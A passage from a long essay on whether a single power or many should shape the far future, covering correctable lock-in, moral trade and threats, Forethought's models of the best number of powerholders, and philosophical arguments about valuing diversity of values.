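The result depends on the quality of the reviews, not their number. If propaganda reduced the chance of correcting bad values to 5%, the long-run chance of having good values would be only 50%, and the founders would have done better to lock in their first choice. Without the propaganda, locking in would still be better if the founders really had a 95% chance of being right, because reviews would lower that to 91%. Overconfident founders will therefore reject reviews they badly need.

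### How a singleton could correct itself

The simplest way for a singleton to avoid stagnating or keeping its errors is to allow a variety of societies within its borders, as Bostrom suggests. This variety could correct a region's mistakes, but it would correct the central authority's mistakes only if that authority wanted to learn. Spinoza's publisher misled the censors by putting "Hamburg" on the title page of a controversial book he published in Amsterdam, but this would not work under a singleton whose censor controlled both cities.

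Scheduled reviews need reviewers who think differently. If ten reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, there is a 97% chance that at least one will notice it. Ten copies of the same mind would all notice it or all miss it, so the chance would still be 30%. A regime that checked its values only by consulting copies of its original AI would therefore be very bad at detecting a mistake that had been there from the start, even though it would be very good at detecting later changes. To find such mistakes, it could also consult AIs with different designs and training, or keep some communities whose children grew up without any built-in loyalty to the regime.

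Amendable rules are harder to get right, because a rule must be hard to change to offer much protection, but it can then protect an injustice too. The United States constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out any amendment to that clause until then. Because this protection had an end date, Congress was able to ban the trade from the first day of 1808. Slavery itself had no end date, and the country abolished it by amendment only after a civil war.

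### Whether rulers would keep these devices

Rulers have a motive to abolish any mechanism that might remove them from power. MacAskill gives the example of 16th-century England, where Mary I burned Protestants and, a few years later, Elizabeth I executed Catholics. He adds that sincere rulers may also have a moral motive. Someone who believes their values are right may think it reckless to let a later government replace those values with fascism. Rulers who expected to live forever would also have far more to gain from staying in power.

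Even a small temptation to abolish the reviews matters if it comes often enough. If the people in power had a 2% chance of abolishing them at each one, the reviews would have only a 13% chance of surviving a hundred rounds. Once they were gone, nothing in the system would bring them back.

Founders could protect the reviews, as they could expiry dates, by building them into the AIs that enforce the rules. But mistakes in the review method could then become permanent. For example, if the founders gave votes only to biological humans and most later minds were digital, the digital minds would need the human voters' consent to get the vote.

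This approach also requires founders who doubt themselves enough to choose it. Several powers negotiating a common constitution might insist on reviews because none would trust the others to decide everything, but a single conqueror would face no such pressure.

### Evidence that would help

Historians could extend Huang's method to other regions. Koyama says the Middle East and India need much more study, and nobody has worked out in detail what might have happened if China had stayed divided. A good test would compare many periods of unity and division within the same regions, controlling for invasions and trade. If inventions consistently increased when censors could no longer act together, the case against a single power would rest less heavily on Europe.

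AI experiments could test the question more directly. Researchers could give a large population of AI agents a constitution with a deliberate mistake, such as a rule that harmed one group without helping anyone. In some runs, a single AI would enforce the constitution everywhere. In others, several independent communities would start with the same mistake but could compete, trade and exchange members. As newer models replaced older ones, the researchers could measure how often each arrangement corrected the mistake and how often it spoiled a good rule, to estimate c and q roughly.

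They could then vary the reviewers, using copies of one model in some runs and very different models in others, and let the enforcing AI propose to cancel the reviews. If a single enforcer with varied reviewers corrected itself as often as the rival communities did, and seldom tried to cancel the reviews, the lack of outside rivals would be a much weaker objection to a singleton. If it corrected factual mistakes but kept moral ones, the objection would still hold for moral mistakes, where it matters most. Although no experiment could run for a million years, even a short one could show whether the chance of abolishing the reviews fell over time or stayed the same.

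## One decider or many: luck, bargaining and threats

A permanent regime is only as good as the values its founders happen to hold. Dividing the universe among many deciders reduces this dependence on luck, but if value is linear in resources, division alone doesn't change the expected value. Suppose each possible decider has a 10% chance of having good values, and the universe's resources are worth 1 if they all go to deciders with good values and 0 if none do. With one decider drawn at random, there is a 10% chance of a future worth 1 and a 90% chance of a future worth 0, so the expected value is 0.1. If a thousand deciders get equal shares, about a hundred of them will have good values, and the future will be worth about 0.1.

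Division makes the result more predictable. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is 0.3 for one decider and about 0.01 for a thousand. But someone who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer the safer option. Any difference in expected value must come from something else, such as diminishing returns, trade, waste, threats, or a selection process that favours some kinds of decider.

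### Returns, waste and selection

Now suppose that value is the square root of the share of resources that good values control. A tenth of the resources then produces about a third of the possible value. One random decider still gives 0.1 on average, because good values end up controlling either everything or nothing, but many deciders give 0.32. Even ten would give about 0.25 on average.

| How value depends on the share in good hands | One decider | Many deciders | Many deciders, if competition burns half of everything |
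|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the share | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Square root of the share | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Square of the share | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

On the square-root view, many deciders could waste up to 90% of resources before they did worse than a single decider. On the linear view, any waste at all puts them behind, so it matters a lot whether races would waste under 1% of resources or nearly all of them. The last row describes someone who thinks one enormous project is worth more than many small ones, and who should therefore prefer the gamble on a single decider.

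How deciders gain power can change the 10% figure. If the struggle for absolute power favours cruel people, as MacAskill fears, one decider might have only a 2% chance of good values. Competition among many could reduce the good share just as much if power-maximizers grow faster. The deciders also have to differ from one another, because a thousand members of one party who agree about everything are equivalent to one decider.

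### A deal instead of a fight

Rivals fighting to become the only decider could agree to divide the prize instead. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions, rational states would prefer some settlements to a risky and costly fight. For example, suppose two powers have equal chances of winning a prize worth 100, and fighting costs each 10. Each expects 40 from a war, so both would do better with any division that gives each side more than 40.

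Rivals may still fight because each has a motive to exaggerate its strength, or because neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. Powell (2006) traces some wars to large, rapid shifts in power. A side that expects to be much weaker next year may attack now, because its rival could demand a larger share later.

Both sides can also do better by compromising than by racing. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines two equally strong groups racing to control the first AGI. One wants to preserve wild ecosystems, and the other wants to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. If each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, a race gives each an expected value of 50. The first group cares most about large animals and the variety of species. Under a compromise, the second group could remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those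 the first group would miss least, and keep some of every species. Each side might then get a guaranteed 60.

Distance makes such bargains harder to renew. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is about 110 million light-years across. Messages from the farthest galaxies would take 55 million years to arrive, and the decisions would take as long to return. Inspectors could check whether a galaxy was keeping its promises, but its rulers might destroy the inspectors. Tomasik suggests making the bargain before anyone leaves, and perhaps settling members of every faction in each galaxy so that they can restrain one another there. But if their descendants' values drift, the original bargain may no longer suit any of them.

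### How moral trade works

Ord calls exchanges like this moral trade, which he defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example from *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015), Victoria cares mainly about animals and Paul about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for what they see as a larger moral gain.

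People who oppose each other can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the donations would cancel out, both should prefer to send the whole $2,000 to a charity they both support. The trade can still be worthwhile if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each sees the two donations together as equivalent to a single $500 donation to their own side. They should still accept if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at the charity as at their own campaign.

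Ord thinks trust is the main practical obstacle to trade. Victoria has to believe that Paul is avoiding meat, and also that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Receipts or a deposit can help with the first problem, but no contract can prove what someone would otherwise have done. Trade can also reward bad behaviour, since someone might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

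Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, presented similar deals to about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. In each scenario, the respondent and someone with the opposite view would each give up a donation to their own side and support a charity instead. Large majorities were open to the idea, but people with stronger views were less willing, and the main practical worry was whether the other side would keep its word. Respondents were no more willing when their partner was a committed opponent, even though stopping that person's donation should have been a bigger gain. The results are encouraging for small donations but are weak evidence of what rulers would do with galaxies.

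Moral trade also requires issues that one side cares about much less than the other does. Pelc argues that political polarization removes such issues by turning every question into a contest between the same two camps. He adds that each party to a moral trade would still prefer the other to agree with them, so trade reduces the harm from disagreement without giving anyone a reason to want more disagreement.

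### Why people might never agree on the good

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that nearly everyone will come to share good values, even with long reflection and excellent advice. If nearly everyone did, there would be little need for trade, and even a dictator might eventually choose well.

They think present agreement is shallow. Nearly everyone wants health and wealth because these help with almost any aim. Once technology makes both plentiful, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, which differs from person to person. Someone who cares only about pleasure might create minds in constant bliss with hardly any desires, but someone who thinks a good life means getting what one wants would see little value in such minds. People have also reflected very little so far, and small differences in their views could grow with further reflection,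 just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions end up far apart.

AI advisers could correct mistakes about facts and logic. But people could choose advisers who share their basic assumptions, as politicians often do, or ignore advice they dislike. Greater wealth may not make them much more generous either. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly estimate that each year billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

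The doubt also holds under different theories of what morality is. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, the correct view may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to follow it. If there are no such truths, nothing leads people with different starting points to the same view. Even two people who want to maximize happiness would have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

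### What trade could rescue

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful that a minority with good values could get much of what it wants through trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a few want to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave nearly all the other galaxies to the few, so each group would get almost everything it wanted. Some groups could also share the same resources. If one values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they might together create people who are both blissful and wise.

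Trade helps much less when everyone's values are linear, since each group then wants every galaxy for itself. With two equal partners, even a shared project almost perfect for both could only roughly double what each gets. Multiplying what everyone gets by a hundred would require a project almost perfect for a hundred different value systems. Similar values don't always help. Two groups that want to fill space with worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

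On a linear view, the result depends mainly on how many resources people with good values control before trade begins. People with linear values would probably buy most of the distant galaxies, because nobody else wants them much. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that people with the right altruistic values might be about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population. If they were one in a thousand people overall, they would be about one in a hundred of those competing for the galaxies.

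### How threats could undo it

Where people can bargain, they can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values. Either way, he would have been better off if Alice had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats of their own, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

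A calculation by Moorhouse and MacAskill shows how much the weight given to bad things matters. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats and use the other 99% well. If good and bad things have equal weight, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction.

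Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that whether trade leads to a mostly great future depends on both the moral view and the control of threats.

| Moral view | If people carry out a small but significant number of threats | If nobody can make such threats |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit, and doesn't give bads much extra weight | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, but gives bads much more weight or limits goods and bads separately | Unlikely | Likely |
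| Linear | Uncertain at best | Uncertain, and unlikely if other linear views want the same resources |

A single decider with no rivals has nobody to threaten or fear, which is a real advantage of concentrating power. Many deciders could set up an authority to punish threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would easily agree on what to forbid. Existing laws ban blackmail and threats of violence, but not every threat that could destroy a lot of value. Refusing to help someone unless they pay, for example, is often ordinary bargaining.

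MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would achieve less than 1% of its possible value on average. The arguments for trade raised his estimate to close to 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. The estimate is a judgement rather than the result of a model, and he and Moorhouse admit that they haven't studied threats in much depth. Even so, it makes survival at least five times as valuable as he had thought.

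### Goods that everyone values a little

People with linear values can gain more from trade if they share a minor goal. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each would most like to fill it with copies of themselves and places no value on copies of anyone else. They all also value civilizations of happy people, but only a thousandth as much. If each person acts alone, they make copies of themselves and get a value of 1. If they all create happy civilizations instead, each person values every one of the million galaxies at a thousandth, for a total of 1,000.

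In general, if people value the shared good m times as much as their private one, a group of N can gain from such a deal only if N is at least 1/m. A single ruler with these values is a group of one, and so would make only copies. A larger example from Forethought divides $100 trillion among personal needs, copies and the shared good, and assumes that people value copies five billion times as much as the shared good.

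| Who decides | Personal needs | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly everything | Nothing |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Spreading power achieves nothing here unless people can act together, and each has a reason to cheat. In the example with a million people, someone who secretly keeps making copies while the rest contribute to the shared good gets about 1,001 instead of 1,000. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would remove that temptation, but one stubborn or confused person could block it. If only 90% had to sign, most people would expect the contract to succeed without them. Some might even edit their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute.

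Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for, and warns against a world of millions of independent states. This supports having both many deciders and a strong common authority. A singleton that answers to a large and varied population could provide both, while a dictatorship would lack the many deciders and a fully competitive world would lack the common authority.

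The argument is weaker if people's values have a different structure. Suppose everyone wants to keep one galaxy and would give away the rest. With two million galaxies, a lone ruler would keep one, but a million separate owners would keep half. If people always spend a fixed share of their wealth on shared goods, as many seem to do with charity today, neither coordination nor the number of deciders makes any difference. The shared good might also be worthless or harmful, as with excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

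A lone ruler might fund shared goods even without partners on Earth. In a large enough universe, many distant agents may reason as the ruler does. The ruler can't influence them, but it could treat its own choice as evidence about theirs and so choose the goods it would like all of them to create. This idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, appeals only to rulers who accept that way of making decisions.

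### How many powerholders would be best?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate the best number of people to share power. The main model begins with three types:

- Bodhisattvas, named after the compassionate figures of Buddhism, want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. The model treats their values as the correct ones.
- Rivals want the same distant resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched space.
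- Easygoers care mostly about what happens nearby and will give up distant galaxies cheaply.

If B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals, the future is worth B/(R + B), or 0 if there are none of either. Let p be the chance that a random powerholder is a bodhisattva and q the chance that they are a rival. With N powerholders, the expected value is:

p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N]

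The bracket is the chance that at least one person wants the distant galaxies, and the fraction is the average share that bodhisattvas then get. If each type is one in 10,000, the expected value is only 0.0001 with a single random ruler but 0.5 with a very large group. The equality between one decider and many assumed that nobody trades, whereas here the easygoers sell nearly everything to the few people who want it.

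Forethought then adds destroyers, any one of whom could reduce the value of the whole future to zero. A destroyer might start a ruinous race through space, as a power-maximizer would, or set off a physical process that destroys the universe. The expected values below follow from the model, with bodhisattvas and rivals still at one in 10,000 each.

| Number of powerholders | No destroyers | One destroyer per million people | One destroyer per 10,000 people |
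|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Almost 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.18 | Almost 0 |

Adding powerholders mainly improves the chance of including a bodhisattva until there probably is one, and after that it mainly adds to the risk of including a destroyer. Forethought guesses that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers, which puts the best number of powerholders at about 10,000. But it gives this risk less weight than the benefits, because other powers would probably notice a destroyer in time.

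If there are no destroyers, adding powerholders, up to about 10⁶, keeps improving the search for bodhisattvas and the funding of shared goods. Debate among equals brings most of its benefits with far fewer people. Ten to a hundred independent people may be enough to free a ruler from flatterers, and about 10⁴ may be enough to include someone who will search every value system for insights. Forethought combines these estimates and puts the best number of powerholders at about 10⁴ to 10⁶.

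The range depends heavily on guesses about how common each type is. Forethought estimates the rate of bodhisattvas by multiplying the chances that someone is committed enough to doing good, reflects in the right way and starts with the right intuitions. Its estimates run from one in four to one in a million. The proportion of rivals matters just as much. If rivals made up 10% of powerholders and bodhisattvas one in 10,000, even an enormous group would achieve only about 0.001. The upper limit for shared goods comes from another guess, that people value these goods anywhere from a millionth as much as their private ones to equally.

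The models also assume that the correct moral view is linear. Diminishing returns would probably favour more powerholders, as in the square-root example. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of many people who seize it, which would probably also favour more powerholders. For these reasons, Forethought thinks the best number is probably above its range.

Finally, the count assumes that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do. Ten thousand employees of the company that built the first AGI would probably be far more alike, so they would count as a much smaller number. The relevant number is how many people with different values share in the decisions, not how many states there are. A world government that answered to a million very different voters would therefore be within the range, while two hundred independent dictatorships would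 fall well below it.

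## Whether diversity of values is worth keeping for its own sake

Trade, debate and shared projects are instrumental reasons to let many people with different values hold power, and these reasons would disappear if a single ruler could achieve the same results. Some philosophers think variety also has final value, meaning that it makes a universe better even if it leads to nothing else. If they are right, the universe becomes worse in one respect whenever everyone in it becomes alike, whether a singleton designed them that way or one kind of agent outcompeted the rest.

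### Lives, cultures and values

People can differ in how they live, in the language and customs they share with others, and in what they value for its own sake. These differences often go together, but not always. Forethought's bodhisattvas all have the same values but want a universe full of many kinds of flourishing beings. A Catholic, a Marxist and a utilitarian in the same suburb may have similar jobs, houses and hobbies and still disagree about nearly everything that matters to them. Two neighbouring villages may speak different languages and cook different food while wanting much the same things.

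Most arguments that diversity is valuable for its own sake are about lives or cultures, so anyone defending diversity of values has to add a step. The most natural one is that some ways of life are open only to people with particular values. An actor can follow a monk's daily routine, but he isn't living a monk's life unless he cares about what the monk cares about. If it is good for the universe to contain both monks and merchants, it is also good for it to contain the values their ways of life require. This doesn't show that people with each of these values should hold power, since a monk can live a monk's life under a ruler with different values.

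### Wholes worth more than their parts

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that we should not assume a whole is worth the sum of its parts. He called a whole "organic" if its value differs from that sum. His example is a person's awareness of something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, and so does awareness by itself, since people can be aware of worthless things. But awareness of a beautiful object is worth far more than the two added together.

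A universe could be an organic whole too. Two ways of life worth 10 each on their own might be worth 25 in a universe that contained both. Moore's principle allows this but doesn't imply it. He also thought that two bad things could form a whole much worse than their sum, so the principle doesn't favour variety in particular. And the parts in his example, a beautiful object and someone's awareness of it, are closely connected. Two civilizations in galaxies that never exchange a signal have no such connection, so someone could accept what Moore says about beauty and still think that the two civilizations together are worth only the sum of what each is worth alone.

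Michael Zimmerman doubts the principle of organic unities in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (2015). Heathwood's *Organic Unities* (2013) describes one way to do without it, by denying that the smaller parts have value of their own. On this approach, merely being pleased is too incomplete a state to be good or bad, and only being pleased about something in particular has value. The values of these larger states can then be added up in the ordinary way. The approach is less useful for explaining the value of variety, because the smallest thing with value would have to be big enough to contain everything that varies.

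### Two paintings and a piece of music

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm argued more directly for variety. He built much of his ethics on the work of Franz Brentano, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm*. From Brentano he took the principle that, other things being equal, it is better to combine two different goods than two similar ones.

Suppose that looking at a certain painting is worth 10, looking at a second, identical painting is also worth 10, and hearing a certain piece of music is worth 9. The two paintings add up to 20, and one painting and the music add up to 19, but Chisholm thought the painting and the music were the better combination. Simple addition still gives the wrong result if the second painting is worth less to someone who has just seen the first, because its value then depends on what accompanies it. Lemos (2010), in *Summation,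 Variety, and Indeterminate Value*, also regards variety as a serious problem for theories that only add.

Critics reply that variety is useful because repetition is boring. Heathwood discusses a version of this dispute about whole lives, in which some philosophers think a life of suitably different days is better than a life that repeats one day, even if every day is equally good. The critics suspect that people who agree are still thinking of boredom. We can remove boredom from the example by supposing that someone forgets each day overnight and enjoys the same perfect day ten thousand times. Anyone who still finds this life worse than one with ten thousand different perfect days must have a reason other than boredom.

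Variety within a life is also different from variety among lives. In Chisholm's example, one person enjoys both the painting and the music, but nobody enjoys the variety of a universe in this way. If variety matters only within a life, a civilization could satisfy the principle by giving every citizen the same varied life.

### A square-root formula for kinds of life

A simple formula shows what it would mean to value variety among lives. Let r be the resources that go to one kind of life, and suppose that this kind contributes the square root of r. The value of the universe is then the sum over all kinds:

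V = √r₁ + √r₂ + … + √rₙ

A total view adds up how good every life is, so it gives 100 units of resources the same value however they are divided, as long as each unit supports equally good lives.

| How 100 units are divided | Square-root formula | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| All to one kind | 10 | 100 |
| 91 to one kind and 1 to each of nine others | 18.5 | 100 |
| 10 to each of ten kinds | About 32 | 100 |
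| 1 to each of a hundred kinds | 100 | 100 |

The two columns use different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Under the square-root formula, ten equal kinds are worth about three times as much as one. If one kind holds 91% and nine others hold 1% each, the result is still worth nearly twice as much as if the nine had died out. So someone who accepts the formula should worry much more about minorities going extinct than about their share shrinking.

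The formula also favours keeping kinds of life that are somewhat worse. Suppose one kind produces half as much value as another from the same resources. The best division of 100 units gives 20 to the worse kind and 80 to the better kind, for a total value of about 11.2, compared with 10 if the better kind gets everything.

A serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind. Dividing chess players into those who use wooden boards and those who use plastic ones raises the value the formula gives the same population by 41%. A better formula would have to measure how different two lives are and give little credit for trivial differences. People who agree that variety matters may disagree about how to measure it, and their choice of measure could determine which future they prefer.

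The formula also doesn't imply that extra resources eventually become worthless. If there were always another worthwhile kind of life to create, a civilization could keep giving one unit to each new kind, and value would grow in proportion to resources, as it does on a linear view. Returns diminish overall only if the supply of new kinds runs out.

### Berlin on goods that conflict

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, thought a good universe would need variety because some good things exclude others. In an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, he describes losing his early belief that all true answers about how to live must be compatible. Machiavelli had shown him that a state like ancient Rome needs proud, brave and sometimes ruthless citizens, and people who practise Christian humility will not build one. Machiavelli preferred Rome but did not say that Christian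 virtues were false. Berlin took a similar example from Giambattista Vico, an 18th-century Italian philosopher. The Homeric Greeks were cruel to the weak, but they created the *Iliad*, and a gentler age cannot make a poem of that kind.

Similarly, strict justice conflicts with mercy, and spontaneity with careful planning. Berlin concludes that a perfect world containing every good is incoherent, because "some among the Great Goods cannot live together." Several societies together can therefore contain a combination of goods that no single society could.

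This makes variety necessary for having the full range of goods, which is slightly different from making it good in itself. But the need is permanent, unlike the need for variety while people are still learning. Berlin also seems to have believed that variety is good in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he thought the critics of the Enlightenment had recognized the inherent value of variety. He admired Herder, a German philosopher who condemned Rome for crushing the cultures of Asia Minor.

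Much longer lives might weaken the argument, since someone who lived for a million years could be a soldier, then a hermit, then a judge. But some goods require a whole life, such as devotion to a single person or cause from youth to death. And a society can't be both one that nobody ever leaves and one that everyone passes through.

Berlin distinguished his pluralism from relativism, which treats values as tastes, like a preference for coffee or champagne. He thought people could understand values very different from their own and see why someone might live by them. There are many such values, but only within what he called the "human horizon". He imagined people who worship wood only because it is wood and can give no further reason. Berlin would not know what they meant, and he would not count wood-worship as one more good. An AI that wants only paperclips seems to be in the same position,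 so Berlin's pluralism gives no reason to reserve a galaxy for it.

His pluralism also raises a problem for the formula. He denied that values have a common measure, so he would not have said that one universe is worth 32 and another 10. On a moderate reading, people can still use judgment to compare particular cases. On a more radical reading, they can't compare conflicting values at all, so a scale from extinction to the best feasible future makes no sense.

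### Cohen on keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. This view has little to do with conservative politics. In one of his examples, someone destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person treated the first statue as a mere container for beauty, when they should have cared about the statue itself. The bias isn't absolute (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Finding Oneself in the Other*), so a large enough improvement could still justify the replacement.

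Cohen's view gives people a reason to keep existing languages, religions and ways of life in the long-run future, even if an AI could design better ones. Keeping them would take very little of the universe's resources, since all of Earth's cultures fit on one planet. But the view is a reason to preserve particular things that already exist, not diversity itself. If only one culture existed, Cohen's argument would give people a reason to keep it but no reason to create a second.

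Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises several problems for Cohen's principle. People don't seem to have a reason to preserve every sandcastle forever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. Cohen has even more trouble explaining why anyone should restore what has been lost. Nebel imagines that All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen wanted to preserve, starts hosting children's parties and becomes a Christian rock label. If the new institution has some value, Cohen's principle gives a reason to keep it and no reason to bring the old college back. In the same way, if shipbuilders replaced all the poets, the principle would protect the shipbuilders.

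Nebel discusses Samuel Scheffler's alternative, on which people have a reason to preserve valuable things that they themselves value. This avoids some of the problems, but it gives descendants who felt no attachment to human cultures no reason to keep them. Nebel prefers to base conservatism on concern for things that can fare well or badly. That clearly protects people, but it protects a culture only if the culture can fare badly even when all its members are doing well.

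We may be able to accept most of Cohen's examples without accepting his principle. Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that someone who only wants the best outcome can count historical significance as a source of final value. If an old culture is worth 10 and its history adds 3, that person should keep it rather than replace it with one worth 12, but should replace it with one worth 20.

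### Cruel values

If diversity of values were good whatever the values were, adding a society that enjoys torture would improve a universe of kind ones. The usual reply is that only variety among good things counts, and Chisholm's principle is already about combining goods. He also thought that pleasure in another's pain is worth less than the same amount of pleasure elsewhere. If organic wholes exist, a happy society of torturers may be even worse than the sum of its pleasures and pains suggests. Berlin likewise allowed no compromise with slavery or with torture for pleasure or profit.

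This reply is reasonable, but it requires someone to draw the line. Torture is easy to exclude, but a society with strict codes of honour, or one that raises children never to question their elders, is harder to judge. A curator who excluded every doubtful case might end up with close to a single set of values. The formula suggests that wrongly excluding a few good kinds would matter little. Excluding one of ten equal kinds and dividing its resources among the rest lowers the total only from about 32 to 30. If the excluded kind was bad, and would have subtracted as much as a good kind adds, excluding it raises the total from about 25 to 30.

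### Is variety only a hedge?

People may like variety because they don't know which life is best and want to avoid betting everything on a mistake. This is a good reason for variety now. MacAskill thinks people should assume they have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, and his viatopia would probably let many moral views flourish. But this reason for variety would disappear once people knew enough to tell which life is best.

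A civilization may be able to learn from other values without anyone living by them. Forethought suggests that some powerholders could tell their AIs to work out the strongest case for every known value system and to invent millions of new ones. If variety is only a source of ideas, a civilization could study these systems, take what it needed and then let everyone live the same way. Anyone who thinks it should still keep the other ways of life must value variety for some reason beyond hedging and learning.

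It is hard to tell whether such a belief is reliable. Human feelings about variety developed when people were ignorant, got bored and depended on one another's different skills. Asking someone to ignore these conditions may not remove their influence. A pluralist like Berlin can also reject the test because it assumes there is one best life to discover.

### Strangers in distant galaxies

If variety adds value, how much value a person's life adds can depend on people they will never meet. On the square-root formula, a unit spent on a new kind of life adds 1. The same unit adds only about 0.05 if 100 units of that kind already exist, even if they are a billion light-years away. It seems strange that lives so far away could make someone's life matter less.

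One answer comes from Moore, who held that a part keeps exactly the same value whether or not it belongs to a more valuable whole. The hundredth monk's life is as good for him as the first monk's was for him, but the two lives add different amounts of value to the universe as a whole.

This answer works as a definition, but it doesn't help much when someone has to choose whom to save. Suppose one unit supports one person. Losing the only member of a rare kind lowers the total by 1, and so does losing 19 of the 100 members of a common kind. Few people would let 19 people die to save one unusual person. The best response is to use the formula only for deciding which lives to create, and to give people who already exist equal claims to rescue. Variety is then one consideration among several, and a fairly weak one when existing people's lives are at stake.

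### Keeping people different by force

A ruler who valued diversity might try to preserve it by forbidding a small community to give up its language, or by designing more children to be monks because monks were becoming rare. These people would be serving a pattern that mattered to somebody else. Diversity could easily become another abstraction to which living people are sacrificed. Berlin quotes the 19th-century Russian writer Alexander Herzen, who attacked such sacrifices to abstractions like progress and the nation.

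Defenders of diversity can answer that valuing something doesn't entitle anyone to force it on others. A society could pay for schools in a minority language and give small communities land without stopping anyone from leaving. This fits Berlin's position that choosing between ways of life is an essential part of being human. But if people are free to leave and most of them prefer the same way of life, variety will decline, and a defender who rules out force has to accept that.

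Digital minds make the question harder, because a mind could be created wanting to be a monk without overriding any earlier wish of its own. It still seems wrong to create someone with a bad life just to add diversity, so each life would at least have to be good for the one who lives it.

### Could a singleton hold more variety than competition?

A singleton could preserve ways of life that competition would probably eliminate, such as those of pacifists or people who don't want to expand. It could also divide resources evenly. Under the formula, ten equal kinds protected by a singleton would be worth about 32, compared with 18.5 if competition left one kind with 91% of the resources and 10 if it left only one kind.

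These figures compare how varied people's lives are. The values of those in power would vary very little in a singleton with one fixed set of values, however varied its inhabitants were. That uniformity matters little for its own sake if the value of variety lies only in the lives people lead, because a varied population under a uniform government would have nearly all of that value. But if the value lies partly in people being able to shape the world by their own values, the inhabitants would lack something important, because their disagreements would change nothing outside their own communities.

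Curated diversity may also be less valuable because of where it comes from. Nebel imagines finding a second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* that turns out to be by the medieval philosopher Averroes. The book might be valuable, but he thinks people would have reason to give it up if they could recover Aristotle's lost original. Likewise, a thousand religions that an AI designed overnight would differ from those people had developed over centuries, even if believers felt the same devotion. This objection doesn't apply to a singleton that protected existing traditions and let them develop.

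Even a protective singleton would keep only the variety it recognized as good. Competing groups might stumble on a way of life that no singleton would have thought of or allowed, as the Homeric Greeks did. But competition would preserve that way of life only if it helped its followers survive, or at least didn't handicap them much. A singleton that reserved some territory for communities it didn't understand, and intervened there only to prevent cruelty, might do better than either a stricter singleton or open competition.

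### Arguments that could change someone's mind

Thought experiments can reveal whether someone values variety for its own sake, though no experiment can show that it is valuable in that way. Suppose a person who values diversity imagines that everyone knows which life is best, nobody gets bored, and AIs have already explored every alternative. If filling the last galaxy with the best life now seems fine to them, they valued variety only for its uses. Another test is whether they would accept slightly less happiness in exchange for a far more varied universe. If they wouldn't, they give variety almost no weight.

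Persuading someone who accepts a total view that diversity matters for its own sake requires a case where adding up welfare seems clearly wrong. Imagine a hundred equally happy civilizations, 99 of them identical and one unique. A natural disaster will painlessly destroy one of them, and nobody elsewhere will ever learn of it. On a total view, it makes no difference which one is destroyed. If losing the unique civilization still seems worse, either the total view leaves something out or the feeling is a habit from ordinary life, where losing something unique also means losing its uses.

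The answer can also depend on facts, especially for a pluralist. If future minds could combine goods that now seem incompatible, a single society could hold more of what Berlin valued, which would weaken the case for having many. Berlin would probably reply that if mercy and justice never conflicted, they would no longer be what people now mean by those words.

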